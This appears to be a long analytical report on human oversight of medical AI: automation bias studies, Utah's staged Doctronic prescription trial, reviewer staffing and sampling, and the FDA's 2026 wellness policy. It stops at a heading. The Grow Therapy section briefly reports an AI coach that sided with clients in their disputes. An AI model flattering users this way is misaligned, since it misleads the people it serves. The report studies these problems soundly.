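In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of all assessments. On this measure, the experts would have done slightly better without the AI.

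*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much better result from a second pathology experiment, a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed cases with and without AI help. Their accuracy improved with the AI more often than it fell. It fell in 32 observations (0.6% of the total), and 12 of those (0.2% of the total) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

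The two rates are hard to compare because both are percentages of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and there was no error to accept. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers adopt a wrong answer in 0.2%, they accept one in ten of its errors. If it is wrong in only 0.4%, the same 0.2% means they accept half. The relevant measure of a safeguard is the share of the AI's errors that reviewers stop.

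Language models have similarly mixed effects. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based experiment, found that physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

#### Attempts to reduce the bias

There is little good evidence that showing reviewers the AI's reasons improves their decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it covers, written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

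Giving reviewers more time may help a little. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate of automation bias stayed at about 7% whether or not the experts were under time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry. The sample was too small to test these differences formally.

A third idea is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Consilium* reports a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But the pathology experts had also made their own estimates first, and they still abandoned 38 correct ones after seeing the AI's. Recording the initial answer at least lets a company check later when a reviewer changed their mind.

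In the Everett trial, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, which suggests that adding a doctor may not raise average accuracy. Supporters of mandatory review can answer that its purpose is to stop rare dangerous outputs, which hardly affect an average. That may be right, but they need evidence that reviewers catch those outputs.

A company could collect that evidence by mixing cases with known errors into its reviewers' work. If reviewers caught 150 of 200 planted errors, the company would know that they stop roughly 75% of errors of that kind, give or take six percentage points. The planted cases would also make errors less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert. The company should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones, and make sure that none reach a patient.

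Reviewers should also record their reasons. *ClinGuard* points out that human review often leaves no structured record of the reviewer's reasons, so nobody can tell later whether a clinician considered the case or just clicked "approve".

### Utah's staged prescription trial

Utah's trial with Doctronic reduces human review in stages. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with the option to request an extension.

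Patients first prove their identity and photograph their prescription label or pill bottle. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent version, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

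| Stage | Patients | When a physician checks | Share of renewals checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | All |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards | All |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, every month | 5–10% |

In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare described physicians checking a 10% sample of decisions in the second stage, but the agreement requires them to check every decision for the 1,000 patients in that stage. The state can amend the terms in writing, though its April 2026 letter also describes physicians reviewing prescriptions soon after they go out.

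In May 2026, when physicians were still approving every renewal, the state published results for the first five months. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal for 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 66 of the 72 recommendations and asked for more information, such as laboratory results, on the other six or so. They considered about nine of the 28 referrals overcautious. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state said it welcomed such caution in a new system and was in no rush to reduce it.

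When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. This shows that qualified reviewers often disagree about what counts as an error, and that missing information was the usual reason for not approving a renewal.

The 97% figure is generous, because the second physician examined only the cases that the first had not approved. If automation bias led the first physician to approve a bad renewal, that renewal would count as a success. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Utah has since started an independent review, which will be more informative if it includes a random sample of the approved renewals.

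In the second stage, if 1,000 requests followed the same pattern, 720 renewals would go to pharmacies before any physician saw them. Neither of two physicians would have approved about 22 of these on the information available, and some of those patients would already be taking the medicine by the time a physician saw the renewal.

#### Is 250 patients enough?

Even if the software made no serious errors in its first 250 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%. The original list had 192 drugs, so if each patient renewed one prescription, there would be fewer than two patients per drug on average. The drugs ranged from vitamin E to apixaban, a blood thinner, and reviewing 250 patients who mostly wanted blood pressure tablets would reveal little about mistakes with blood thinners. The agreement counts the first 250 patients overall, but reviewing the first 250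 renewals in each category of medicine would be a much better test.

The agreement lists measures for judging the trial, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but doesn't set the levels that count as passing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves on. A number agreed in advance would be harder to relax than that wording once the company and the state both wanted the trial to succeed.

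Monthly samples in the last stage would reveal common problems quickly but rare ones slowly. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous and physicians checked 10% of renewals, the software would have to issue about 30,000 before physicians had a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous case. Reports from patients and pharmacists would probably reveal such a problem sooner.

#### The dispute with the licensing board

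The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the software's questions may be more thorough than what some patients get now. Both points can be true, since a list of questions may reveal a side effect without prompting anyone to consider whether a better drug exists.

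The state refused to suspend the trial because a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer to the board's objection in the first stage, but the objection is stronger in the later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It rates the risk in cases where physicians and software disagreed as minor to moderate at most. It adds that outside testers had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

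Utah has since approved other trials with similar stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that chooses among eight acne creams and gels. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they are issued, and then reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The shorter review period is reasonable for drugs whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla met the licensing board before the trial, and the board chose the physician who oversees the reviews. HealthDay also reports that the state kept the Doctronic programme but dropped two drugs from its list.

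Another trial applies staged review to exercise. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Expect Fitness software that assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire and drafts home exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Licensed physical therapists review the plans at first, and the company needs written approval from regulators to reduce that review. Requiring approval is safer than reducing review automatically after a set number of patients, because regulators have to look at the results first.

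The review may also need to become stricter again when the tool changes. In a commentary that TechTarget cites, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after a customer has accepted it, and those changes get less scrutiny than the original did. If the company adopts a new model or adds drugs to the list, the affected renewals should go back to the first stage.

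### How many reviewers, and how fast?

Suppose a service has one million users and its software flags 2% of them each week. Reviewing those 20,000 cases at five minutes each would take about 1,670 hours a week, or 42 clinicians working 40 hours each, with no allowance for breaks, holidays or training. If each hour costs $100, the service would pay about $167,000 a week, or 17 cents per user per week. A subscription could cover that, but a free app might struggle to.

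The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the threshold for flagging users. If the software flagged 10% of users to avoid missing anyone, the service would need about 208 reviewers. Most of the extra cases would probably be false alarms, and reviewers who see many false alarms may become less attentive, as users do.

A service that promises to finish each review within an hour needs more staff than its weekly number of cases would suggest. Spread evenly over the week, 42 full-time reviewers put ten people on duty at a time, who can clear 120 cases an hour. If 240 cases an hour arrive on a busy evening, the queue grows by 120 every hour, and a case that arrives after three hours has to wait three hours. The service would need about 20 reviewers on duty on those evenings, and some of them would have little to do at other times.

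Trusted Contact's reviewers aim to finish in under an hour, which may be fast enough for a message to a friend. Suppose that software flags 1,000 conversations as possible suicide crises and 200 of them are real. Reviewers stop 90% of the 800 false alerts, which spares 720 people a needless disclosure, but they also wrongly stop 5% of the real ones. If two more people come to harm while they wait, 12 people miss timely help because of review. Review is still worthwhile unless missing that help is more than 60 times as bad as a needless disclosure. Some people would say it is, particularly where the danger is immediate, so the case for review is strongest when danger builds over days.

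When a watch detects a possible cardiac arrest, it has to call emergency services before anyone reviews the alarm. An hour's review would stop nearly every false call, but it would finish too late to save anyone. Even a two-minute review would lower the chance of survival, which falls with each minute without resuscitation. The emergency dispatcher is then the first trained person to assess the alarm. A company that wanted its own clinician involved could have one join the call while the ambulance was on its way.

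### Choosing which conversations to read

Many services will not have a clinician read everything, so they need a way to choose what to review. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US company Grow Therapy oversees an AI coach that its clients use between therapy sessions. Over about ten months, clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach.

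Two language models process each message. One writes the coach's reply, and the other checks for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the second model finds a serious concern, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. The software therefore takes a safety-critical action automatically, and the therapist reviews it afterwards.

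Later, another model scores every conversation for safety, empathy and other qualities. Psychologists and clinical social workers first read the safety events and a higher share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The reviewers found that the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources when they didn't need them. Someone in the middle of a panic attack would then lose access to the coach until a therapist restored it. The team adjusted the threshold, and Scult and colleagues say this reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either. The reviewers also found that the coach sided with clients in their disputes with other people. The team gave the coach less of the earlier conversation, and its scores improved.

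Reviewers confirmed flagged conversations as lower quality at about four times the rate of unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say that flagging captures "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". That depends on the share of conversations the software flags, which they don't report. If it flags 10%, then at that rate only 31% of the poor conversations are flagged. The other 69% are among the unflagged conversations, most of which clinicians don't read. The software would have to flag 20% of conversations to capture half of the poor ones.

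Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. The paper usefully describes how such a system operates, but an outside team would need to confirm that the system works as well as they say.

### Finding what the software missed

Reviewers who see only flagged cases can tell how many flags are wrong, but not how many dangerous cases the software missed.

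In the earlier example of a service with one million users, 2,000 might be in serious danger in a given week. If the software flags 20,000 people, including 1,400 of those in danger, the other 600 are among the 980,000 it did not flag. Reviewers of the flagged cases would find that 7% are real, but they could not tell how many people the software missed, because the figure would be 7% whether it missed 60 or 6,000.

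Reviewers can estimate how many people in danger the software missed by reading a random sample of unflagged cases. If they read 5,000 in a week, they should find about three such people. That rate, 0.06%, implies about 590 missed people among the 980,000 unflagged cases. The software caught 1,400 others, so its sensitivity is about 70%.

That estimate is very rough because it depends on three cases. By chance alone, the true number missed could be from about 120 to 1,700, which would put sensitivity between 45% and 92%. If the service took a sample this size every week for ten weeks and found 31 cases in total, the range for sensitivity would narrow to about 62–77%. At five minutes a case, checking the weekly sample would take about ten more full-time reviewers.

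A service can make better use of reviewers' time by having them read more of the cases that fell just below the threshold, where missed events are probably most common. It then has to weight the results by each case's chance of selection, so that a case with a one in ten chance counts as ten cases and one with a one in 200 chance counts as 200. It should still select some cases purely at random, because a case that the software scored as completely safe may be the most serious failure.

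Random sampling has two further limits. First, it reduces privacy, because reviewers have to read conversations from people who gave no sign of needing help. Users should know this before they start, and the service can remove names and other identifying details. Second, the record may not show whether the system missed something. A psychologist can often recognise suicidal thoughts in a transcript, but a cardiologist can't tell from an hour of normal pulse readings whether the wearer had an irregular rhythm later that night. To find events that a watch missed, researchers have to give a random group of wearers a separate test, such as an ECG patch or a blood pressure cuff.

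### The case against mandatory review

The simplest objection to human review is that it takes clinicians' time, and clinicians are scarce. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. If a physician must approve every renewal, patients there still have to wait for the same few physicians. In the first stage of the trial, the software gathers the information but can't issue a renewal when no physician is available.

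Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that difficulty getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. The company has an interest in these figures, and they don't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Still, a patient who runs out of a blood thinner while waiting for approval can have a stroke, so the comparison should include harm caused by delays.

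Delay could cancel the benefit of review. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 renewals, including 30 that neither of two physicians would approve, as in Utah's early results. If three of those 30 would harm the patient and reviewers catch two of the three, review prevents two injuries. But if the wait causes 20 patients to run out of medicine and two of them are harmed, review causes as many injuries as it prevents. If physicians replied within an hour, hardly anyone would run out, and review would be clearly worthwhile.

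Scult and colleagues make a different objection, that reviewing every output may reduce safety. They cite research showing that even motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. As software improves, its errors become rarer and harder to notice, but the clinician's approval still reassures everyone. However, clinicians reading cases can set their own pace and take breaks, so the comparison with continuous watching is imperfect. Planting errors among the outputs would show whether the clinicians' attention was falling.

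They also say that reviewing everything is not feasible at scale. This is true of approving each of the coaching service's replies before it goes out, because the client would have to wait for a clinician at every turn of the conversation. Reading every conversation afterwards is more feasible. At five minutes each, all 352,649 would have taken about 29,400 hours, or 17 people working full-time for ten months. Grow Therapy has more than 25,000 clinicians in its network, so the obstacles are cost and boredom rather than a lack of qualified people.

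These objections are strongest where a mistake is mild or easy to reverse and waiting is harmful. They are weak for a new dose of a powerful drug or a harder exercise plan for a heart patient, where the user can usually stay on the existing treatment until a clinician replies. Renewals fall in between, because the existing treatment can run out while the patient waits. For low-risk drugs, the software could issue a 30-day supply immediately and leave any longer renewal to a physician, who would then have weeks to ask for a blood test or notice that the patient needs a different medicine.

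## The limits on a wellness product

A company can avoid paying clinicians to review its product's output by limiting what the product claims and does. In the US, a product that stays within the FDA's general wellness policy needs no FDA review before it goes on sale, and the policy doesn't require anyone to check the product's output. But the product can't use its sensors to warn users about a named disease, tell them how to treat one or raise a medical alarm.

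The FDA issued the current version of the policy on 6 January 2026. It is guidance, which binds neither companies nor the agency, but part of it describes a law. Since 2016, the law has excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that this exclusion doesn't cover hardware, or software that links a healthy lifestyle to a particular disease. For those products, the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules. The FDA could therefore start regulating a sleep-tracking ring by changing its guidance, but regulating a simple sleep diary app would take a new law.

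### The two-part test

To qualify, a product must be for general wellness only, and it must present a low risk to its users and to other people.

General wellness covers aims that don't mention disease, such as fitness, sleep, weight management and relaxation. It also covers some claims about chronic disease, if experts widely accept that healthy habits make a difference to the disease and the company words the claim cautiously. For example, an app may say that exercise "may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure", but it may not claim to treat obesity or an anxiety disorder.

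A product fails the risk test if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people unless specific controls are in place. The FDA also advises companies to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type.

One of the FDA's examples is a wearable that uses microneedles to estimate blood glucose for people without diabetes who want to know how food affects them. Its purpose counts as wellness, but it doesn't qualify as a wellness product because the needles pierce the skin. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*, reported that such a wearable would qualify, which is the opposite of what the FDA wrote. A wearable that estimated glucose with light could qualify, although a wrong reading from it would be just as misleading.

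The risk test is mostly about physical harm from the technology. It doesn't consider how often a product is wrong or what a user might do after a wrong reading. For an app that records workouts, the FDA acknowledges that inaccuracy is a risk but accepts it if the company makes no claims about disease.

### What a sensor may show

The main addition in 2026 allows a wellness product to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability (the variation in the time between beats) using sensors that do not pierce the skin. The results must be only for wellness. The product must not substitute for a device the FDA has authorised, and its output must not prompt or guide specific clinical action. If it shows numbers like those doctors use, the company must have validated them.

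A product that meets these criteria may display values, ranges and trends, and relate them to sleep, activity, stress or recovery. Any one of the following takes it outside the policy:

- a reference to a specific disease or diagnostic threshold
- an alert or prompt that recommends specific clinical action
- guidance on treatment
- a claim to be "medical grade", clinically accurate or a replacement for an authorised device
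- a stated purpose of diagnosing, screening for, monitoring or managing a disease

The list applies to advertising and labels as well as to the software, so marketing alone can turn a wellness product into a medical device.

### The four conditions on a notice

A wellness product may notify a user that seeing a health professional may help when a reading is outside the range appropriate for wellness use. The notice has to meet four conditions:

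1. It doesn't name a disease or medical condition.
2. It doesn't call the reading abnormal, pathological or diagnostic.
3. It contains no clinical threshold, diagnosis or treatment recommendation.
4. It doesn't provide ongoing alerts or monitoring intended to manage a disease.

At a town hall on 11 February 2026, FDA officials explained how these conditions apply to thresholds. A resting pulse of 100 beats per minute is an accepted clinical threshold for tachycardia, or fast heart rate. A wellness product may use that number to decide when to send a notice, but the notice may not show the number or mention tachycardia. The product also may not use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal, but it may show a threshold that the user has chosen or one based on the user's typical readings.

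For a designer, the policy comes down to five choices:

| | Inside the policy | Outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Higher than usual for you" | "Abnormal", or the name of a disease |
| Threshold | A hidden clinical limit, or a visible personal one | A visible clinical limit |
| Repetition | A notice when a reading leaves the usual range | Continuing alerts to manage a disease |
| Marketing | Fitness, sleep or recovery | "Medical grade", or screening for a disease |
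| Action | Suggesting that a professional evaluation may help | Recommending a treatment or another specific clinical step |

These conditions restrict what a notice contains, but the policy doesn't require a product to send one. A band could record a resting pulse of 150 for a week without notifying the wearer. Strictly, this would not be a missed event, because a wellness product isn't meant to monitor for any disease. But a wearer who has received one notice may reasonably expect another the next time something is wrong.

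### Two messages about the same pulse

Suppose a fitness band finds that a woman's resting pulse has averaged 112 over the past three days, when it is usually between 62 and 70. This message should be within the policy, provided the company has validated the band's pulse readings:

> Your resting heart rate has averaged 112 over the past three days. Your usual range is 62 to 70. If you weren't expecting this, it may help to check with a health professional.

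This one is outside it:

> Warning: abnormal heart rate. Your resting pulse is over 100, so you have tachycardia, possibly from atrial fibrillation. Ask your doctor for a beta-blocker. We'll alert you every day until your heart rate is under control.

Both messages tell her that her pulse is high. The acceptable one compares it with her usual range, while the other calls it abnormal and compares it with 100, a clinical threshold. A wellness product can show the 112 because it is a reading, and the range of 62 to 70 because it comes from her own data.

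The unacceptable message also names two conditions. The second is a guess, since an average pulse shows how fast the heart is beating but not whether the rhythm is irregular. Suggesting that she ask for a beta-blocker is a treatment recommendation, whereas the acceptable message only suggests checking with a professional and leaves the decision to her. Sending daily alerts until her heart rate is "under control" is ongoing monitoring to manage a condition.

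The acceptable message here is more specific than the FDA's sample notice, which tells the user that their resting heart rate "was high over the past few days" and advises them to check with their doctor if they didn't expect this. It adds the woman's figures, which give her doctor a starting point.

Even the better message doesn't tell her that she needs an ambulance rather than an appointment if she also has chest pain. To add that, the company would have to recommend a specific action for a specific symptom, which the policy seems to rule out, though the FDA doesn't discuss emergency advice of this kind. The company could put the advice on a general help page, but she might not look there.

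### Hard cases

#### Telling a relative about unhealthy eating

The FDA gives the example of an app that records food and alerts the user, a relative or a health care provider to unhealthy eating. The FDA doesn't consider this a device function, because its purpose is weight management and recording food isn't dangerous in itself. Alerting someone else therefore doesn't take a product outside the policy.

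The example has no conditions about consent or accuracy. Suppose a student is recovering from anorexia, and the software alerts her mother whenever she eats a dessert. The alerts could encourage the student to restrict her food again. The policy would not cover a company that claimed to treat anorexia, but a company that makes no such claim can send this family the same alerts and still be covered. A careful company would let users choose who gets the alerts and warn people with eating disorders not to use the feature.

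#### A blood pressure value on a fitness band

The FDA's policy also gives the example of a wristband that shows sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help its wearer assess activity and recovery. The band qualifies if the company has validated its blood pressure values and nothing about it implies a medical use. It could show a reading of 150 over 95, but it couldn't add that this is in the range for hypertension.

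Apple's cleared hypertension notification does the opposite, naming the disease but giving no blood pressure reading. McDonagh and colleagues point out that doctors may struggle to advise a patient who has an alert but no values. The wristband does provide a value, but the doctor hears about it only if the wearer realises it is worth mentioning.

How far to trust that value depends on what "validated" means. The FDA said at the town hall that it has no specific requirements for validation. A company can rely on its own tests. The FDA encourages companies to publish their tests, but a company only has to be ready to provide a summary on request.

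Suppose a band's readings are correct on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. A wearer whose true upper reading is 135 would see a number below 130 about 27% of the time. If the error came from poor calibration at setup, it would recur every morning, so averaging a month of readings wouldn't remove it.

The review *Wearable devices in the management of hypertension* concludes that current evidence doesn't show wearables to be accurate or useful enough for clinical monitoring or guiding treatment. Wearers should use a validated cuff to check any reading that might affect their care. The FDA published draft guidance on clinical testing of cuffless blood pressure devices on 23 January 2026, according to Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance*. A wellness company could follow it, but the wellness policy doesn't require it to.

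#### An adaptive plan for a user with heart disease

An exercise app might read the user's pulse from a watch and adjust the next session. If the company sells it to the public for fitness, it probably qualifies as a wellness product, even though some buyers will have heart disease. If the company sells the same app to help people live well with heart disease, it probably doesn't.

The FDA's policy is confusing about whether a wellness product can mention a disease. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* notes that the FDA lets companies claim that a product may help people live well with a disease, but also lists references to specific diseases as disqualifying. *Refresh on General Wellness*, Roberts and Deoras's slides for the town hall (2026), makes an exception to that list for products with this kind of lifestyle claim. But Deoras also said that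 such products don't use sensors to measure the body. An app that encouraged heart patients to walk and had them log their walks by hand could therefore qualify, but one that set their training load from their pulse could not, and it would also look a lot like treatment guidance.

The rule gives companies a reason not to ask about heart disease. An app that asks and then adapts the plan looks like a medical device. An app that never asks can remain a fitness app, but it can then interpret the lower heart rate caused by a beta-blocker as better fitness. A safer option is to ask about heart disease and turn away users who have it. The FDA would probably accept this, since in its microneedle example it treats a warning against use by people with diabetes as a sign that the purpose is wellness.

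#### A notice every week

The FDA's condition on repeated alerts depends on what the alerts are for, and it doesn't specify a maximum number. An app that reports every Monday, as part of a fitness summary, that the user's resting pulse was high the week before is probably within the policy. The same messages are outside it if the company presents them as a way to see whether a heart medicine is working.

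A notice that continues unchanged for eight weeks is harder to classify, because it begins to look like monitoring, whatever the company calls it. A cautious design would send one notice, keep the trend visible in the app, and send another only if the pulse returned to its usual range and then rose again, or if it rose much further. This would also reduce alert fatigue, but a user who missed the first notice might never see another. The app could therefore repeat the notice until the user opens it, rather than until their pulse falls. Repeating a notice to make sure it is read would be hard to describe as managing a disease.

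### How the FDA changed its mind about blood pressure

The FDA published a draft of the wellness policy in 2015 and a final version in 2016, then revised it in 2019 to reflect the change in the law. The 2019 version did not mention notifications. According to Cooley, the FDA still treated alerts as evidence that a product was diagnostic when it wrote warning letters to companies, including one to Owlet Baby Care in October 2021.

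The dispute before the 2026 revision was about Blood Pressure Insights, a feature WHOOP had launched for its fitness band. According to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the user calibrates the band once with an ordinary cuff, and each morning the software estimates their blood pressure from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow patterns during sleep.

The FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter on 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), which classed WHOOP's blood pressure feature as a medical device that the company was selling illegally without authorisation. WHOOP had argued that the feature was for wellness and wasn't intended to diagnose anything. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", whatever a company says it is for.

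The FDA also cited the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge, which showed readings against a target range, and WHOOP's website, which listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade" insights. WHOOP's disclaimers didn't change the FDA's view, because the agency had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA also did not accept that the feature was low risk. A falsely low reading could convince someone with hypertension that their blood pressure was normal. If a doctor then found a high reading, they might put it down to white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by being at the clinic, and the patient could go untreated.

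The FDA extended this position to the whole market in September 2025. In *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025), it told consumers not to use unauthorised blood pressure features on any smartwatch or ring, and said that these products were neither solely for wellness nor low risk.

Less than four months later, the new policy used a wristband that estimates blood pressure as an example of a low-risk wellness product. FDA officials describe the revision as a clarification, but Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) more accurately calls it a departure from the agency's earlier position. The guidance doesn't answer the letter's argument about false reassurance or cite evidence that wristbands had become more accurate.

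The FDA closed the WHOOP case on 17 June 2026. Its closing letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), cited both the new policy and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labelling, but didn't list the changes. The FDA said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", and that this applied to no other product. Some of the original objections would still apply today, since "medical-grade" claims remain outside the policy and a coloured gauge might imply a clinical judgement.

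### The dispute over the boundary

Supporters of the policy argue that full device review would keep useful, low-risk tools off the market. Al-Faruque quotes the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying "let's let the market decide" if companies don't claim to be medical grade. In Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market*, Rene Quashie of the Consumer Technology Association predicted "a slew of innovative tools" within two years. STAT's *Blood pressure tech floods the market after FDA relaxes wearables oversight* reports that on the day the guidance came out, the smart ring maker Oura began discussing which features it could release sooner.

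Some doctors agree with the policy. "We don't need the federal government to be regulating fitness trackers", said the physician Jorge Nieva (Pratt, 2026, *FDA signals softer stance on health devices*). Gregory Curfman, executive editor of JAMA, argues that low-risk wellness software isn't a medical device under current law, which the FDA has to follow (Craven, 2026, *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*). This is a good defence of leaving a simple fitness app alone, but it is weaker for a wristband with a blood pressure sensor, which the FDA has chosen not to regulate as a device.

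The limits also help prevent products from making claims their data can't support. A resting pulse of 112 can come from a fever, anxiety, dehydration or a heart problem, and a band that measures only pulse can't identify the cause. A notice that named one cause would often be wrong, and would imply evidence that the company may not have.

Critics reply that a notice without a reason is less useful and easier to ignore. In MedTech Dive's *FDA guidance eases wearables oversight. But experts have questions about what's next*, Scott Danzis, a lawyer at Covington, asks what a user is supposed to do when a product tells them to talk to their doctor: "about what?" Showing a personal baseline, as in the acceptable message above, answers part of this objection because it gives the user something concrete to report, although they still won't know how serious it is.

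Companies could test how much the missing reason matters by randomly sending some users a notice with their readings and others a notice without them, then counting how many in each group contacted a health professional within a month. Testing a notice that named a disease would be harder, because a company would need FDA authorisation to sell a product that sent one.

Another complaint is that the FDA hasn't defined the ranges "appropriate for general wellness use". Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* and Claire Davies, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, both raised this in January. At the town hall the following month, the FDA partly answered it by confirming that a company may use a clinical threshold internally, but the agency doesn't require one. One band could notify its wearer at a resting pulse of 100 and another only at 130, and a buyer comparing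 them might have no way to know.

The most serious criticism is that a product's intended use is a poor guide to its risk. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, argues that consumers rarely make the distinctions that regulators do. People with depression use wellbeing apps, and people worried about their hearts use wearables that promise heart health. In *It's time to rethink how wellness apps, devices are regulated*, Henry reports that Whyte compares wellness products to dietary supplements. US supplement makers must print disclaimers, but studies suggest that consumers may still overestimate the evidence for the claims. The FDA made a similar point about disclaimers in its letter to WHOOP.

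Sullivan, Shlesinger and colleagues (2026) add in *General Wellness or Medical Device?* that the policy doesn't address informational and behavioural risks, meaning harm that may result from what a product tells people. These risks include missed events and false reassurance, which a test based on needles, implants and lasers can't detect.

Regulating products by how people use them would also cause problems. It could turn every bathroom scale into a medical device, because people with heart failure may weigh themselves daily to check for fluid. Whyte suggests that the FDA consider what a product does as well as what its maker claims. Apps that only support healthy habits could stay as they are, while products that interpret an individual's readings or influence decisions about seeking care would need better validation and clearer disclosure of the evidence. Under that standard, a product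 that suggests seeing a health professional would be expected to have more evidence behind it, whereas current policy allows such a notice without any FDA review.

Whyte's proposal would cost companies more and might drive some small ones out of the market. But publishing how often a product's notices are right, and how often it fails to send one when it should, would cost far less than a full device review. Makary's argument also depends on this information, because buyers can't favor the more accurate product without knowing which one it is.

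Buyers can't substitute the wellness label for that evidence, because it doesn't certify that a product is safe or effective. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules on manufacturing quality, cybersecurity or adverse-event reporting for these products. The public knows how many serious injuries were associated with Abbott's glucose sensors because Abbott reported them to the FDA. If a wellness band gave falsely low blood pressure readings and some wearers had strokes, the FDA would not make the company report the strokes.

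## Rules and responsibility beyond the wellness limits

The wellness policy does not cover a tool that tells users they may have a particular disease, monitors a patient's disease or directs treatment. Such a tool is a medical device, and the company has legal duties before and after the sale.

### What a medical device has to do

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). The class largely determines how much evidence a company needs before it can sell the product. Most class II devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, which doesn't require comparison with an earlier product. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding review.

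A cleared tool can still miss most cases. Apple's hypertension notification received clearance with a sensitivity of about 41%. But because the feature went through review, doctors know that figure and can warn patients about it.

A device maker also can't change its software freely. If Apple lowered the threshold for its notification, for example, it would probably need to make a new submission to the FDA. Alternatively, a company can describe future changes and how it will test them in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device. After the sale, the company must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days of learning of them.

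The US exemption for clinical decision support means that some software for doctors is not subject to medical device rules. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, even if an app lists its sources under each answer, because patients are not professionals and usually can't tell whether the sources support the advice.

### The FDA's paper on generative AI

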